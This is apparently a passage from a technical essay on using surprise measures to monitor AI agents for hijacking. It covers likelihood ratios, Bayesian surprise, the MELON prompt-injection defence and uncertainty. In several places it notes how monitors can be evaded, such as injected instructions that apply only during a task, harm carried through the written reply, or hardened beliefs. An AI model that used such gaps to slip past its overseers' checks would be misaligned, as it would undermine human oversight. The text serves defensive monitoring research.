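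Maguire and colleagues suggest that surprise depends on how hard it is to fit an event into what a person already knows. Rain fits a rule that it rains once a week, but it contradicts a forecast of sunshine. Maguire and Keane (2006), in *Surprise*, found that average surprise at unexpected outcomes fell from 4.95 to 4.46 out of 7 when they supplied a cause, such as a power cut that would have stopped an alarm clock. This fall was small compared with the gap between unexpected and expected outcomes, which scored only 1.88. Two experiments in Gerten's *Understanding Unpredictability* suggest that unexpectedness matters rather than ease of explanation.

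Whichever account of human surprise is right, a monitor should take the cause of an action into account. It should respond differently to an export that the owner requested than to one caused by planted instructions.

### Comparing two explanations of the same action

The likelihood ratio is the standard way to compare explanations. Let p(x) be the probability of action x if the agent is behaving normally, and q(x) its probability under a rival model, such as an agent that an attacker has hijacked. The logarithm of the ratio is a difference between two surprisals:

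log₂(q(x)/p(x)) = [−log₂ p(x)] − [−log₂ q(x)]

An action gets a high score if it is surprising for a normal agent but not for a hijacked one. An agent hijacked to steal customer data, for example, might export the table with probability 0.5. If the export has a surprisal of 9.97 bits under the model of a normal agent and 1 bit under the model of a hijacked one, it scores 8.97 bits, which means it is 500 times as likely under the second model. If both models give each customer record the same 0.001 probability of being opened, opening any one of them scores 0.

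This score has the strongest theoretical support of any considered so far. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if both models are accurate, no other score based on the action catches more of the rival's actions at the same false-alarm rate. Surprisal alone is the special case in which the rival picks uniformly at random from a fixed list, because the rival's surprisal is then the same for every action and subtracting it doesn't change the ranking.

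In the shop, the list of options changes from step to step, so the rival should give equal probability to each option on the current list. Opening one of the 1,000 records then scores 9.97 − 9.97 = 0 bits. Exporting the table, which is one of three options, scores 9.97 − 1.58 = 8.38 bits.

A ratio can also detect behaviour that is too predictable, such as 100 heads in a row from the coin that normally lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The sequence has a surprisal of 15.2 bits under the normal model and 0 if the coin has two heads, so the ratio favours the two-headed coin by 15.2 bits.

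Turning a ratio into a probability that something is wrong also requires knowing how common hijacked agents or two-headed coins are.

### Using a background model as the rival

Designers seldom have a good model of an attack. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found a way to build a rival model from normal data alone. They were working on identifying bacteria from DNA. Software for this task can confidently assign an unknown species to a known group, and they cite estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of genomic sequences belong to bacteria not yet identified.

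The researchers first tried surprisal. They trained a model on DNA from known bacteria and used it to score sequences from both known and unfamiliar bacteria, but the scores distinguished the two with an AUROC of only 0.626. The model's probabilities depended heavily on the share of the DNA letters G and C in a sequence. This share ranges from 16.5 to 75 per cent across bacteria, but it is a poor guide to whether a sequence contains the patterns of a particular group. An unfamiliar sequence could look probable because it had a favourable mix of letters.

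The team then trained a second model, with the same design, on copies of the DNA in which they had replaced letters at random. Replacing between 10 and 20 per cent of the letters usually worked well. This damages the distinctive patterns while leaving much of the general composition intact, so the second model learns mostly background. The score is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, added up over the sequence:

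Σ [log p(x_d | x_<d) − log p₀(x_d | x_<d)]

Here x_d is the letter at position d, x_<d is everything before it, p is the normal model, and p₀ is the background model. Where both models predict the background equally well, their log-probabilities cancel, leaving the contribution of the distinctive patterns. This version subtracts the background model's log-probability from the normal model's, so low scores are suspicious.

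The ratio significantly outperformed raw probability on images and matched or beat the best existing methods on the DNA task. However, Ren and colleagues used some unfamiliar examples, bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, to choose settings such as the replacement rate. They then tested the ratio on bacteria discovered later. They report that simulated unfamiliar data can also be used to choose the settings.

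The approach also applies to text, where much of the background is common words. For a language model, an obvious pair is the base model and a copy of it fine-tuned on healthy runs of the shop's agent. The base model has learned ordinary English and the format of tool calls, but not the shop's habits.

In the earlier comparison of token scores, the maximum ranked a harmless reply with a rare surname (12 bits) above a harmful refund to an unfamiliar account (9 bits). Suppose the base model also gives the surname 12 bits, because the name is rare everywhere, but gives the account only 4 bits, because it hasn't learned that this shop always sends refunds to the account that paid. Subtracting the base model's scores leaves 0 bits for the surname and 5 bits for the account, so the harmful refund ranks higher.

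The same cancellation can hide a harmful message. If the message is worded so oddly that both models assign it equally low probability, its score is close to zero.

### Subtracting the length of a description

A file compressor can replace the background model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, describe a method that Joan Serrà and colleagues published in 2020, which used standard image compression such as PNG. A compressor gives common patterns short files and rare ones long files, so a file of L bits corresponds roughly to a probability of 2^−L. The image's surprisal under the rival is therefore about L, and the score becomes

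−log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Subtracting the number of bits a compressor needs for an image from the model's surprisal can correct the image models' failure with house numbers, which averaged about 7,300 bits of surprisal against about 10,600 for the familiar kind of photograph. If a compressor needed 11,000 bits for a typical photograph and 7,000 for a typical house number, the scores would be −400 and 300, so the house number would be more surprising.

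Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem offer a general reason why such corrections help. If data come from a source Q, their average surprisal under a model P is

KL(Q‖P) + H(Q)

The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits the new data. H(Q) is the entropy of the data, which is low for simple images whatever the model. A simple, unfamiliar source can therefore have low average surprisal even if the model describes the normal data perfectly. When the monitor subtracts the surprisal under a reference model R, the entropy cancels, leaving

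KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖R)

The score now depends on which model fits the new data better. The typicality test by Nalisnick and colleagues accounts for the entropy of the normal data, but not the entropy of the incoming data. A ratio can also score one item at a time. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure experimentally how much of the problem is due to entropy, and they accept that poorly fitted models may contribute.

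In psychology, Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, arrived at a very similar subtraction. They argue that people are surprised when they notice a pattern where they expected only noise. This would explain the astonishment at a lottery draw of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. They measure surprise as randomness deficiency:

δ(x | P) = log₂(1/P(x)) − C(x | P)

The first term is the surprisal. C(x | P), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces x, given access to the probabilities P. Any particular sequence of 30 fair coin tosses has a surprisal of 30 bits. An irregular sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so its deficiency is about 0. For 30 zeros, Maguire and colleagues use the 18 characters of "Print thirty zeros" as a rough description length, which gives a deficiency of 30 − 18 = 12.

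No program can calculate the shortest description of everything, so in practice C also has to come from a compressor. Maguire and colleagues wrote a compressor for the Irish lottery, which then drew six numbers from 45. It gives short codes to small or repeated gaps between numbers. Every draw has a surprisal of 23 bits, but the compressor describes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 in 12 bits, so that draw has a deficiency of 11 bits.

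They then showed 130 students five lines of lottery numbers. One line came from a real, randomly generated ticket, and a computer had selected the other four for having shorter descriptions. The students ranked the lines by how likely each was to be the real one. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time, but 64 per cent of the students picked the real line, and 66 per cent did so with a second ticket.

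The experiment shows that people notice such patterns and use them to judge where something came from. It is less direct evidence about surprise, because the instructions deliberately never mentioned it. The design also favoured anyone who chose the least regular line, because only the false lines had been selected for regularity. The compressor was also crude, and used 31 and 30 bits for the two real tickets, more than their surprisal of 23.

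Description length is most useful to a monitor when measured over several actions. Suppose the shop's agent opens customer records 1 to 50 in order, which would be one way to copy the customer table without exporting it. Each opening is an arbitrary choice with a contrast of 0, and its surprisal minus the entropy of the prediction is also 0. If the agent normally chooses records independently, the sequence has a surprisal of 498 bits. A compressor might describe "records 1 to 50" in about 30 bits, so the deficiency would be about 468 bits.

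Nobody would have to anticipate this method of theft. Maguire and colleagues see that as the main advantage of randomness deficiency, because people can notice a striking pattern before they can explain it. However, an employee who asks the agent to check the first 50 accounts would produce the same pattern.

### Rerunning the agent without the user's task

A monitor can also compare explanations by changing what the agent reads. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file the agent will read. An agent's actions normally depend on the user's task, but an agent following planted instructions will probably do the same thing whatever the task was.

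The relevant ratio is P(action | tool results) / P(action | user's task and tool results). Suppose an agent reads an order with probability 0.97 when a customer has asked about a parcel, but 0.01 if someone removes the question. The ratio is about 0.01. A hijacked agent might export the customer table with probability 0.99 when it has the question and 0.95 when it doesn't, a ratio of 0.96. Surprisal based on the hijacked agent's own probabilities would miss this export, but the missing dependence on the task still gives it away. (A monitor could also remove a tool result instead of the task.)

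MELON compares tool calls rather than calculating these probabilities. At each step, it runs the agent normally and also runs a masked copy. The copy receives the tool results, but instead of the user's task it gets a neutral instruction to summarise them and carry out any instructions they contain. If the agent's next tool call closely resembles one that the copy has made, MELON stops the run before the call executes.

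Several details turned out to matter. Zhu and colleagues tested them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, against the strongest of four attacks, which succeeded 0.95 per cent of the time against the full system:

- Simply deleting the user's task, without a neutral instruction, raised the attack's success to 2.70 per cent. Without an instruction, a copy may imitate the earlier tool calls.
- The copy often obeys planted instructions sooner than the agent, which may first work on the user's task. MELON therefore remembers all the copy's earlier calls. Comparing only calls made at the same step raised the attack's success to 1.75 per cent.
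- Comparing the agent's written text as well as its tool calls raised the attack's success to 17.33 per cent, because the two runs can make the same call while writing different things around it.

The full test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with 629 attack cases. MELON cut the average success rate of the four attacks from 16.06 to 0.24 per cent with GPT-4o, from 15.78 to 0.95 per cent with o3-mini and from 28.50 to 1.27 per cent with Llama 3.3.

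When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 80.41 per cent of its tasks unprotected but 68.04 per cent with MELON. A version of MELON that also repeated the user's request to the agent raised completion to 76.29 per cent and let 0.32 per cent of attacks succeed. Running the masked copy also roughly doubles the number of model calls.

MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 9.28 per cent. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to find instructions somewhere else and follow them, for example by completing a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these cases as real security risks rather than errors. But people delegate work this way, and a comparison that ignores the user's task cannot show whether the user meant the agent to follow the instructions it found.

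For comparison, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o read each tool result and judge whether it contained malicious instructions. This detector raised no false alarms on the ordinary tasks, and 1.27 per cent of attacks succeeded. But it stopped the run whenever it found an attack, even one the agent would have ignored. Under attack, the agent completed only 20.83 per cent of its tasks with this detector, compared with 58.78 per cent with MELON.

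In the shop, MELON could distinguish the two exports. The masked copy never receives the owner's request, so if the owner asked for the export, nothing would prompt the copy to make it. If instructions planted in a customer's file caused the export instead, the copy would probably make the same call. The refund to the thief would still pass, because MELON treats every user's task as legitimate.

Zhu and colleagues also derive a bound on each error rate. If the monitor uses n copies of the model, each with a different neutral instruction, and averages the similarities, the bound is exp(−2n(θ − μ)²), where θ is the threshold and μ is the average similarity for the kind of run in question. Harmless runs must average below the threshold and hijacked runs above it. With a threshold of 0.5, an average of 0.3 for harmless runs and 100 copies, the bound on false alarms is about 3 in 10,000. But the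 formula assumes that the copies make independent errors, and copies of one model reading the same text are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Running 100 copies at every step would also be expensive.

### What a rival model leaves out

The main objection to likelihood ratios is that they detect only actions the rival model makes likely. The next table scores the shop's cases, in bits, against three invented rivals. The first chooses at random from the available actions. The second, a data thief, gets the agent to export the data table with probability 0.5 and issue a refund with probability 0.01. The third, a refund fraudster, gets the agent to issue a refund with probability 0.9 and is no more likely than normal to cause an export. No rival favours a particular customer record.

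| Case | Random choice | Data thief | Refund fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens one of 1,000 records | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Exports the table unasked | 8.38 | 8.97 | 0 |
| 3. Exports the table at the owner's request | 8.38 | 8.97 | 0 |
| 4. Refunds a thief | 0.15 | −4.91 | 1.58 |

A monitor looking only for data theft would treat the fraudulent refund as reassuring, and one looking only for refund fraud would give the export no weight. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe a similar condition. For a ratio to work, the reference model should fit the new data at least about as well as it fits normal data.

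MELON's failures fit the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that it missed across the three models. In 73 per cent of them, the planted instructions worked through the agent's written reply, such as by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so there was no harmful tool call to match. In another 15 per cent, the agent used information it already had while the copy looked it up again. An attacker who knew about MELON might also write instructions that apply only when the agent is handling an order, which the copy might not follow because it no longer has the task. And if the agent exports the table by mistake, without planted instructions, nothing would prompt the copy to repeat the export.

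One response is to average several rivals. With equal weights on the data thief and the refund fraudster, the export scores 7.97 bits, only 1 bit less than against the thief alone. But adding more rivals can lower the score much further. It falls to 2.58 bits if the thief is one of 100 equally weighted rivals and none of the others favours exports.

Including random choice as one of the rivals protects better against unforeseen failures. Suppose the agent has 50 tools and starts deleting supplier contracts, which has a one-in-a-million probability under both the normal model and the data thief. If the thief is the only rival, the deletion scores 0 bits. If the monitor gives 90 per cent of the weight to the thief and 10 per cent to a rival that picks any tool at random, the deletion scores about 11 bits, and the export still scores 8.82 bits.

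So the objection is serious for a monitor with one narrow rival, but much less serious for one that reserves some weight for the unexpected. Changing the rival can't help much with the refund to the thief, however. A rival can give the refund a probability of at most 1, so the score is at most the refund's surprisal under the normal model, 1.74 bits. Repeated refunds would expose a fraudster. With the fraud model as the rival, each refund adds 1.58 bits, so ten in a row would score 15.8 bits if the refunds were independent, though a faulty batch of products could produce the same run.

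## The case for flagging actions that change the monitor's beliefs

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an action favours one explanation of the agent's behaviour over another, but not how probable either explanation was to begin with. A monitor can account for both by giving each explanation a starting probability, updating these probabilities after every action, and raising an alarm when an action changes them a lot. An improbable action that has no bearing on whether the agent has gone wrong doesn't change these probabilities, so it raises no alarm.

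This change in belief is Bayesian surprise. Itti and Baldi (2005), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, argue that only an uncertain observer can be surprised, and that the same data may surprise one observer and not another. They therefore define surprise by what the data do to an observer's beliefs:

S(D) = Σ P(M | D) log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)]

This is the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior. P(M) is the prior probability of hypothesis M, P(M | D) is its posterior probability after the data D, and the sum runs over all hypotheses.

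### Updating on an export

Suppose the shop's monitor gives a probability of 0.001 to the hypothesis that the agent's aims have changed. An agent with changed aims would export the customer table with probability 0.5, and a normal agent would do so with probability 0.001. When the agent exports the table unasked (case 2), Bayes' theorem gives

P(changed | export) = (0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.001) = 0.334

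and the surprise is

0.334 log₂(0.334/0.001) + 0.666 log₂(0.666/0.999) = 2.41 bits

The export is 500 times as likely under changed aims, yet the monitor still assigns a higher probability to unchanged aims. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) describes a theory of coincidences by Griffiths and Tenenbaum that fits this situation. In that theory, a coincidence is an event that an alternative explanation accounts for better than the accepted one, but the alternative still has too little support to be adopted. If such events continue, the coincidence becomes evidence for the alternative. Here, a second export would raise the probability of changed aims to 0.996.

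Opening a particular one of 1,000 customer records (case 1) has a probability of 0.001 under both hypotheses, so the monitor's beliefs don't change and the surprise is 0. Itti and Baldi use this kind of event to criticise outlier detection. They call an observation that is very improbable under every hypothesis a false positive, because it is a strong outlier but doesn't help anyone choose between the hypotheses.

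*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* shows that surprisal is the sum of Bayesian surprise and a remainder. The remainder is the average surprisal of the event under each hypothesis, weighted by the hypotheses' updated probabilities. The table gives the split in bits, to one decimal place.

| Case | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
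| 1. Opens one of 1,000 records | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 2. Exports the table unasked | 9.4 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| 3. Exports the table at the owner's request, which the monitor has not read | 9.4 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| 4. Refunds a thief | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |

The surprisal of the export is slightly lower than before because the prediction now allows for changed aims. In case 3, the surprise would be close to 0 if the monitor read the request, since an agent would probably obey the owner whether or not its aims had changed. Case 4 scores 0 if both kinds of agent are equally likely to refund a customer with a plausible story. To catch the thief, the monitor would need hypotheses about customers as well as the agent.

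### Why television snow stops being surprising

*A Computational Theory of Surprise* (Baldi, 2002) illustrates the difference with "snow", the random black and white dots on an old television with no signal. Snow is very boring to watch, yet each frame has enormous surprisal because no one could have predicted its exact pattern.

When a television loses its signal and shows snow, with each of 10,000 dots black or white at random, every frame has about 10,000 bits of surprisal. If the viewer gave a probability of 0.001 to losing the signal, the first frame makes that hypothesis almost certain, which is a Bayesian surprise of 9.97 bits. The second frame barely changes the viewer's beliefs, so its Bayesian surprise is about 0. Only the onset is worth noticing, since the possible causes Baldi lists include a storm, a curious toddler and a military putsch. Similarly, a shop agent that makes up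 a random reference number for every reply would keep setting off a surprisal monitor but would soon stop setting off one that tracks Bayesian surprise.

Unfortunately, Bayesian surprise also fades as theft continues. The first export scores 2.41 bits, the second 1.54 and the third only 0.006, because by then the monitor's probability that the agent's aims have changed is already close to 1. The score also doesn't show whether that probability rose or fell. If the monitor reads the owner's request after the first export and lowers the probability from 0.334 back to 0.001, the drop scores 0.58 bits. An alarm should therefore depend on the probability that something is wrong, as well as on how much that probability has just changed. Bayesian surprise by itself is better suited to selecting actions for closer review.

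People's eyes seem to be drawn to this kind of surprise. Itti and Baldi recorded 10,192 rapid eye movements from eight people watching 50 video clips, including street scenes, video games, news, sport and commercials. Four people watched each clip. The researchers scored every location on the screen with six measures and compared the places where people looked with places chosen at random.

Bayesian surprise best predicted where viewers looked. It scored nearly 20 per cent higher than the runner-up, a measure of how much a location stood out as an outlier, and 60 per cent higher than local entropy, the best measure based on still images. About 72 per cent of eye movements went to locations with above-average surprise, rising to 84 per cent where all four viewers looked at the same place. Surprise differs from the outlier measure because a light blinking against a still background, for example,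 remains an outlier but is surprising only for a moment.

The experiment provides little evidence about danger, since commercials and sport attract attention too. The surprise scores came from simple statistical models of colour, orientation, motion and similar features in small patches of the image, not from measurements of anyone's beliefs. Itti and Baldi acknowledge that the models leave out what the viewers knew or expected.

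### Deciding whether to update or start again

The shop's monitor so far has two fixed hypotheses. Another kind of monitor learns how often the agent takes each action. When the agent departs from its usual behavior, this monitor can either treat the departure as one more observation among thousands or treat the old observations as no longer applicable.

Bayes factor surprise, which Liakoni and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses this choice. In the notation of Modirshanechi and colleagues, it is

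S_BF = P(y; π⁰) / P(y; πᵗ)

where y is the observation, π⁰ is the set of beliefs the observer started with and πᵗ is its current beliefs. A high value means that the observation fits a fresh start better than it fits everything learned since. This is a likelihood ratio whose rival is the monitor's own starting point, so nobody has to write a model of an attack.

The ratio determines how much of the past to discard. If p_c is the probability that the agent's behaviour changes abruptly at any given step, and m = p_c/(1 − p_c), then

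γ = m S_BF / (1 + m S_BF)

new beliefs = (1 − γ) × (current beliefs, updated) + γ × (starting beliefs, updated)

When γ is near 0, the monitor updates its current beliefs with the observation, and when γ is near 1, it returns to its starting beliefs and updates those instead. Because γ is also the probability that a change has just occurred, it is convenient to use for an alarm.

The next table assumes that p_c is 0.001 and that the monitor started by treating every available action as equally likely.

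| Action | Probability at a fresh start | Current probability | S_BF | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the order | 0.333 | 0.970 | 0.34 | 0.0003 |
| Replies to the customer | 0.333 | 0.029 | 11.5 | 0.011 |
| Exports the table | 0.333 | 0.001 | 333 | 0.25 |
| Opens one of 1,000 records | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

After an export, the monitor gives a quarter of the weight (γ = 0.25) to a fresh start. Opening a record leaves γ at 0.001, which is the assumed rate of change, p_c. The result is sensitive to that assumption, and raising p_c to 0.01 would raise γ after an export to 0.77.

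With equal starting probabilities, the logarithm of the export's ratio is 8.38 bits, the same score it had against a rival that chooses at random. Bayes factor surprise becomes more distinctive when the starting beliefs contain some knowledge, such as how customer-service agents generally behave. An action that is common among other agents but rare for this one would then suggest that someone had replaced or reconfigured it. Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that a good fit with the starting beliefs instead lowers an event's surprisal, because an observer who allows for a possible change when making predictions considers the event more probable.

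Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, wanted a measure that also depends on how committed the observer is. Their confidence-corrected surprise is

S_CC = Σ π(θ) log₂ [π(θ) / p̂(θ)]

where π(θ) is the observer's current probability for hypothesis θ, and p̂(θ) is the probability that a naive observer, who began with all hypotheses equally likely, would give it after seeing the event.

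They illustrate it with colleagues waiting to hear which of four candidates will become chief executive. One colleague thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that candidate 1 is the favourite and a 25 per cent chance that candidate 2 is. Another has no opinion and gives each candidate a 25 per cent chance of being the favourite. Suppose both think the favourite has a 97 per cent chance of winning and the other three candidates have 1 per cent each. Both colleagues then give candidate 2 a 25 per cent chance of winning overall, so a win by candidate 2 has 2 bits of surprisal for each of them. But the confidence-corrected surprise is 4.18 bits for the committed colleague and 2.99 bits for the one with no opinion.

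The measure is also quick to compute, because the monitor doesn't have to update its beliefs first. For the shop's two hypotheses, the unasked export scores 8.95 bits. The measure's drawback is that an uninformative action doesn't score zero. Opening a customer record scores 0.99 bits because the monitor is confident that the agent is normal, while the naive observer favors neither hypothesis.

### Estimating beliefs with a language model

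All these calculations need explicit probabilities for hypotheses, which a language model doesn't automatically supply. One way to get them is to ask the model the same question many times. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) did this in *AUTODISCOVERY* to find scientific hypotheses worth testing. Their system proposes a hypothesis about a dataset, writes and runs code to test it, and measures how much the result changes the model's belief in the hypothesis.

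The system asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it. If the model answers "true" k₁ times before and k₂ times after, the system represents the two states of belief as beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a proportion:

prior = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

posterior = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence between the belief distributions before and after seeing the evidence. The system counts it only if the average belief crosses 0.5, so evidence that just strengthens an existing belief doesn't count.

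Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with a budget of 500 hypotheses per run. It found 5 to 29 per cent more results that surprised the model than other search methods did. In a separate study of more than 500 hypotheses, 67 per cent of the discoveries that surprised the model also surprised human experts. This suggests that shifts in a model's beliefs are not just noise, although the evidence concerns scientific findings and not an agent's conduct.

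A monitor could ask a model, "Is this agent pursuing something other than its task?" Suppose the model answers yes once in 30 attempts before the export and 24 times in 30 afterwards. The average belief rises from 0.06 to 0.42, and the KL divergence is about 16 bits, but the system would record no surprise because the average is still below 0.5. The formula pools both sets of answers, so the average would reach 0.5 only if at least 29 of the 30 later answers were yes. A monitor would need a much lower cut-off.

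Sampling also measures small probabilities poorly. Even if all 30 answers are no, the average belief is 0.03, so the method needs about 1,000 answers to represent the shop monitor's prior of 0.001. Repeated answers from one model are also not independent evidence, so asking more often narrows the distributions without giving the monitor new information about the agent.

Another approach is to describe each hypothesis to the model, ask how likely the action would be under each, and apply Bayes' theorem outside the model. This produces a proper update and lets the designer set the prior as low as they like. But it covers only the hypotheses someone thought to describe, and the model may be bad at estimating what a hijacked agent would do.

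A third option is to compare predictions, which requires no hypotheses about motives. Postdictive surprise, one of the measures in the taxonomy by Modirshanechi and colleagues, is the change in an observer's predictions about what it will see, not in its beliefs about causes. A monitor could ask a model what the agent would do in some standard situation, first without showing it the export and then with it. The situation has to stay the same, or the predictions will change because the task has moved on. This comparison doesn't show why the predictions changed. A new instruction from the owner might alter them as much as one planted by an attacker.

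The hypotheses must be broader than the actions, whichever method a designer uses. Zarcone and colleagues cite Levy's result that the change in belief caused by a word equals the word's surprisal if the observer's beliefs are about which complete utterance the speaker is producing. The same would apply to a monitor whose hypotheses were complete trajectories. Each trajectory either contains the observed action or doesn't, so the remainder in the earlier table would be zero, and every arbitrary choice would again count as surprising.

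### Beliefs that harden

The most common objection to Bayesian surprise is that new observations change an experienced observer's beliefs too little. Baldi showed that, in simple cases, the average surprise from each new observation falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations so far. Wang, Zeng and colleagues argue in *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) that an experienced observer may therefore overlook rare but important events. Their example is the J particle, which lived much longer than other particles of its class. If physicists had averaged this one observation in with the rest, it would barely have changed their beliefs about particle lifespans.

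Within minutes, the shop's monitor could become so confident in the agent that an export would barely change its beliefs. If an agent with changed aims would export the table at half of its steps, each step without an export roughly halves the odds that the agent's aims have changed. Ten such steps reduce the probability from 0.001 to about one in a million. An export would then score 0.004 bits, compared with 2.41 bits before those steps.

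But this happens only because the monitor treats an agent as either normal or changed for the whole run. If it allows a 0.001 chance of a change at every step, as Bayes factor surprise does, the probability of changed aims settles at about 0.002 during uneventful steps. An export then scores about 3.5 bits however long the agent has behaved well. Confidence-corrected surprise also stays sensitive after a long record of good behavior, because it compares the monitor's beliefs with those of a naive observer who has no history.

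How much the monitor's beliefs harden also depends on what it is learning. Suppose it estimates how often the agent exports the table, starting with every rate equally likely. If the first export comes after 1,000 steps without one, it has 9.97 bits of surprisal and a Bayesian surprise of 0.61 bits. If the agent has already made 100 exports in 100,000 steps, the next has almost the same surprisal, 9.95 bits, but a Bayesian surprise of only 0.007 bits. Bayesian surprise is therefore much higher for a new kind of event than for a rare one whose frequency is well established. This is useful, but the monitor could miss an export caused by an attacker at a shop whose owner regularly requests exports.

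Wang and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to track whether a system is still learning how inputs relate to outputs. Mutual information measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. Their measure is the change in its estimated value when m new observations join n old ones:

MIS = Î(n + m) − Î(n)

If the underlying relationship is stable, the change should stay, with probability at least 1 − ρ, within

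log((m + n)/n) ± √(2m log(2/ρ)) · log(m + n)/(m + n)

A value above the upper limit or below the lower one counts as a surprise. For the shop, the input could be the customer's request and the output the agent's action. If the agent began exporting the table regardless of what customers asked, the link between request and action would weaken. MELON similarly looks for actions that don't depend on the user's task.

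Wang and colleagues tested their measure in simulations where the output was the remainder after dividing the input by 10. The measure stayed within its limits while the system explored new inputs normally. It fell below them when random digits replaced the outputs or when the system observed the same point 100 times, and rose above them when the rule began producing new values. Surprisal and a version of postdictive surprise fluctuated or drifted without a clear signal. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new measure, because each scenario tested a response that the measure's own theory predicted.

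They also used it to manage sensors mapping simulated air pollution, where new sources kept appearing. When the measure detected a changed relationship, the system split its data into two sets, one for the old process and one for the new. It continued both and dropped whichever produced another such surprise first. Across four sampling strategies, this cut the average mapping error by 24 to 76 per cent.

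This is good evidence for the measure as a way to manage learning, but runtime monitoring is harder. The measure needs at least two new observations before it can react, and one export among hundreds of ordinary actions would hardly affect the estimate. It would therefore be a poor way to stop a single theft, though it could reveal a gradual loss of focus over many runs. The limits also assume that there are far more possible inputs and outputs than observations, which isn't true of an agent with only a few tools.

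### Events outside every hypothesis

A belief-based monitor can also miss an event because none of its hypotheses covers it. If deleting supplier contracts has a one-in-a-million probability under both of the monitor's hypotheses, a deletion has no Bayesian surprise, just as it scored 0 bits against the data thief alone. By Itti and Baldi's reasoning, flagging the deletion would be a false positive, like flagging the opening of an arbitrary record, but here the monitor's beliefs stay the same because its list of hypotheses is incomplete. If both probabilities were exactly zero, Bayes' theorem would give no answer because it would require dividing by zero.

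Baldi recognises this limit. Low surprise shows that the data no longer change an observer's opinion of the available models, but those models could all be wrong. He adds that it is still hard to describe mathematically how people come to reject a whole class of models without having a replacement.

A catch-all hypothesis helps here, as a random-choice rival did for likelihood ratios. If the monitor assigns a prior of 0.001 to the hypothesis that the agent picks among its 50 tools at random, the deletion raises that hypothesis's probability to 0.95 and scores 9.2 bits. The monitor can also track the remainder, the part of surprisal that no hypothesis explains. If the remainder keeps exceeding what the hypotheses predict, the list of hypotheses needs revising. Neither method helps when the unforeseen harm consists of ordinary-looking actions.

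### Harmless changes that shift beliefs

Bayesian surprise responds to good reasons for changing one's mind, many of which are innocent. If the owner asks the agent to start preparing monthly accounts, its behaviour changes, and a monitor using Bayes factor surprise would be right to report it. Baldi separates surprise from relevance for a similar reason. Someone searching the web for a car who finds a picture of Marilyn Monroe may be very surprised, but the picture has nothing to do with the search.

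Adding a hypothesis about harmless change helps a monitor that raises alarms based on the probability of changed aims, but it can make a monitor that uses total Bayesian surprise more likely to raise an alarm. Suppose the prior probability that the agent has a new, legitimate task is 0.01, and that it would also export the table half the time under such a task. After an export, the probability of a legitimate task rises to 0.77, and that of changed aims rises to only 0.077, compared with 0.334 without the added hypothesis. Yet total surprise roughly doubles, from 2.41 to 4.90 bits, because the export now provides more information about what the agent is doing.

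The innocent explanation can also conceal a theft. If both hypotheses predict the export equally well, the export can't change their relative odds, so the monitor has to look for evidence that can, such as a request from the owner or the address the agent sends the file to.

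## The case for flagging moments when the model is uncertain

Of the four kinds of surprise, only predictive entropy is available before the agent chooses an action. If the prediction is split between refunding a customer and refusing, the monitor can make the agent pause, look something up or ask a person. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that agents urgently need uncertainty estimates because they now make costly bookings, modify databases and issue irreversible commands.

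A monitor that scores each tool call before the call runs, as Anthropic's does, can prevent harm too, so timing alone isn't a decisive advantage. But high entropy also suggests a remedy, since an uncertain agent may do better with more information. There is also good evidence that language models make more mistakes when they are uncertain.

### Entropy over tokens, actions and meanings

Token entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token prediction is. Action entropy does the same for the actions available at a step, such as reading an order or issuing a refund. Semantic entropy measures how spread out the possible answers are in meaning, regardless of wording.

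Suppose a customer asks when a parcel left, and the agent is equally likely to write "It left on Tuesday", "Your parcel left on Tuesday", "We sent it on Tuesday" or "Tuesday". Each reply starts with a different token, so the token entropy at the first word is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. All four replies mean the same thing, so that meaning has a probability of 1 and the semantic entropy is 0. If two of the replies said Thursday instead, and the first tokens still all differed, the token entropy would stay at 2 bits but the semantic entropy would rise to 1 bit. In both cases, the action entropy is 0 if the agent is certain to reply.

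Grouping by meaning is harder for tool calls than for sentences. Lin, Lan and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) that whether two actions are equivalent also depends on their consequences for the task. Refunds of £50 and £500 differ by one character but have very different consequences. Exporting the customer table and copying its records one at a time look very different, but both extract the same data.

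### How semantic entropy works

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) made semantic entropy widely known with *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning the model may answer differently if asked again. For example, when asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, a model might sometimes correctly say KRAS G12C and sometimes say KRAS G12D.

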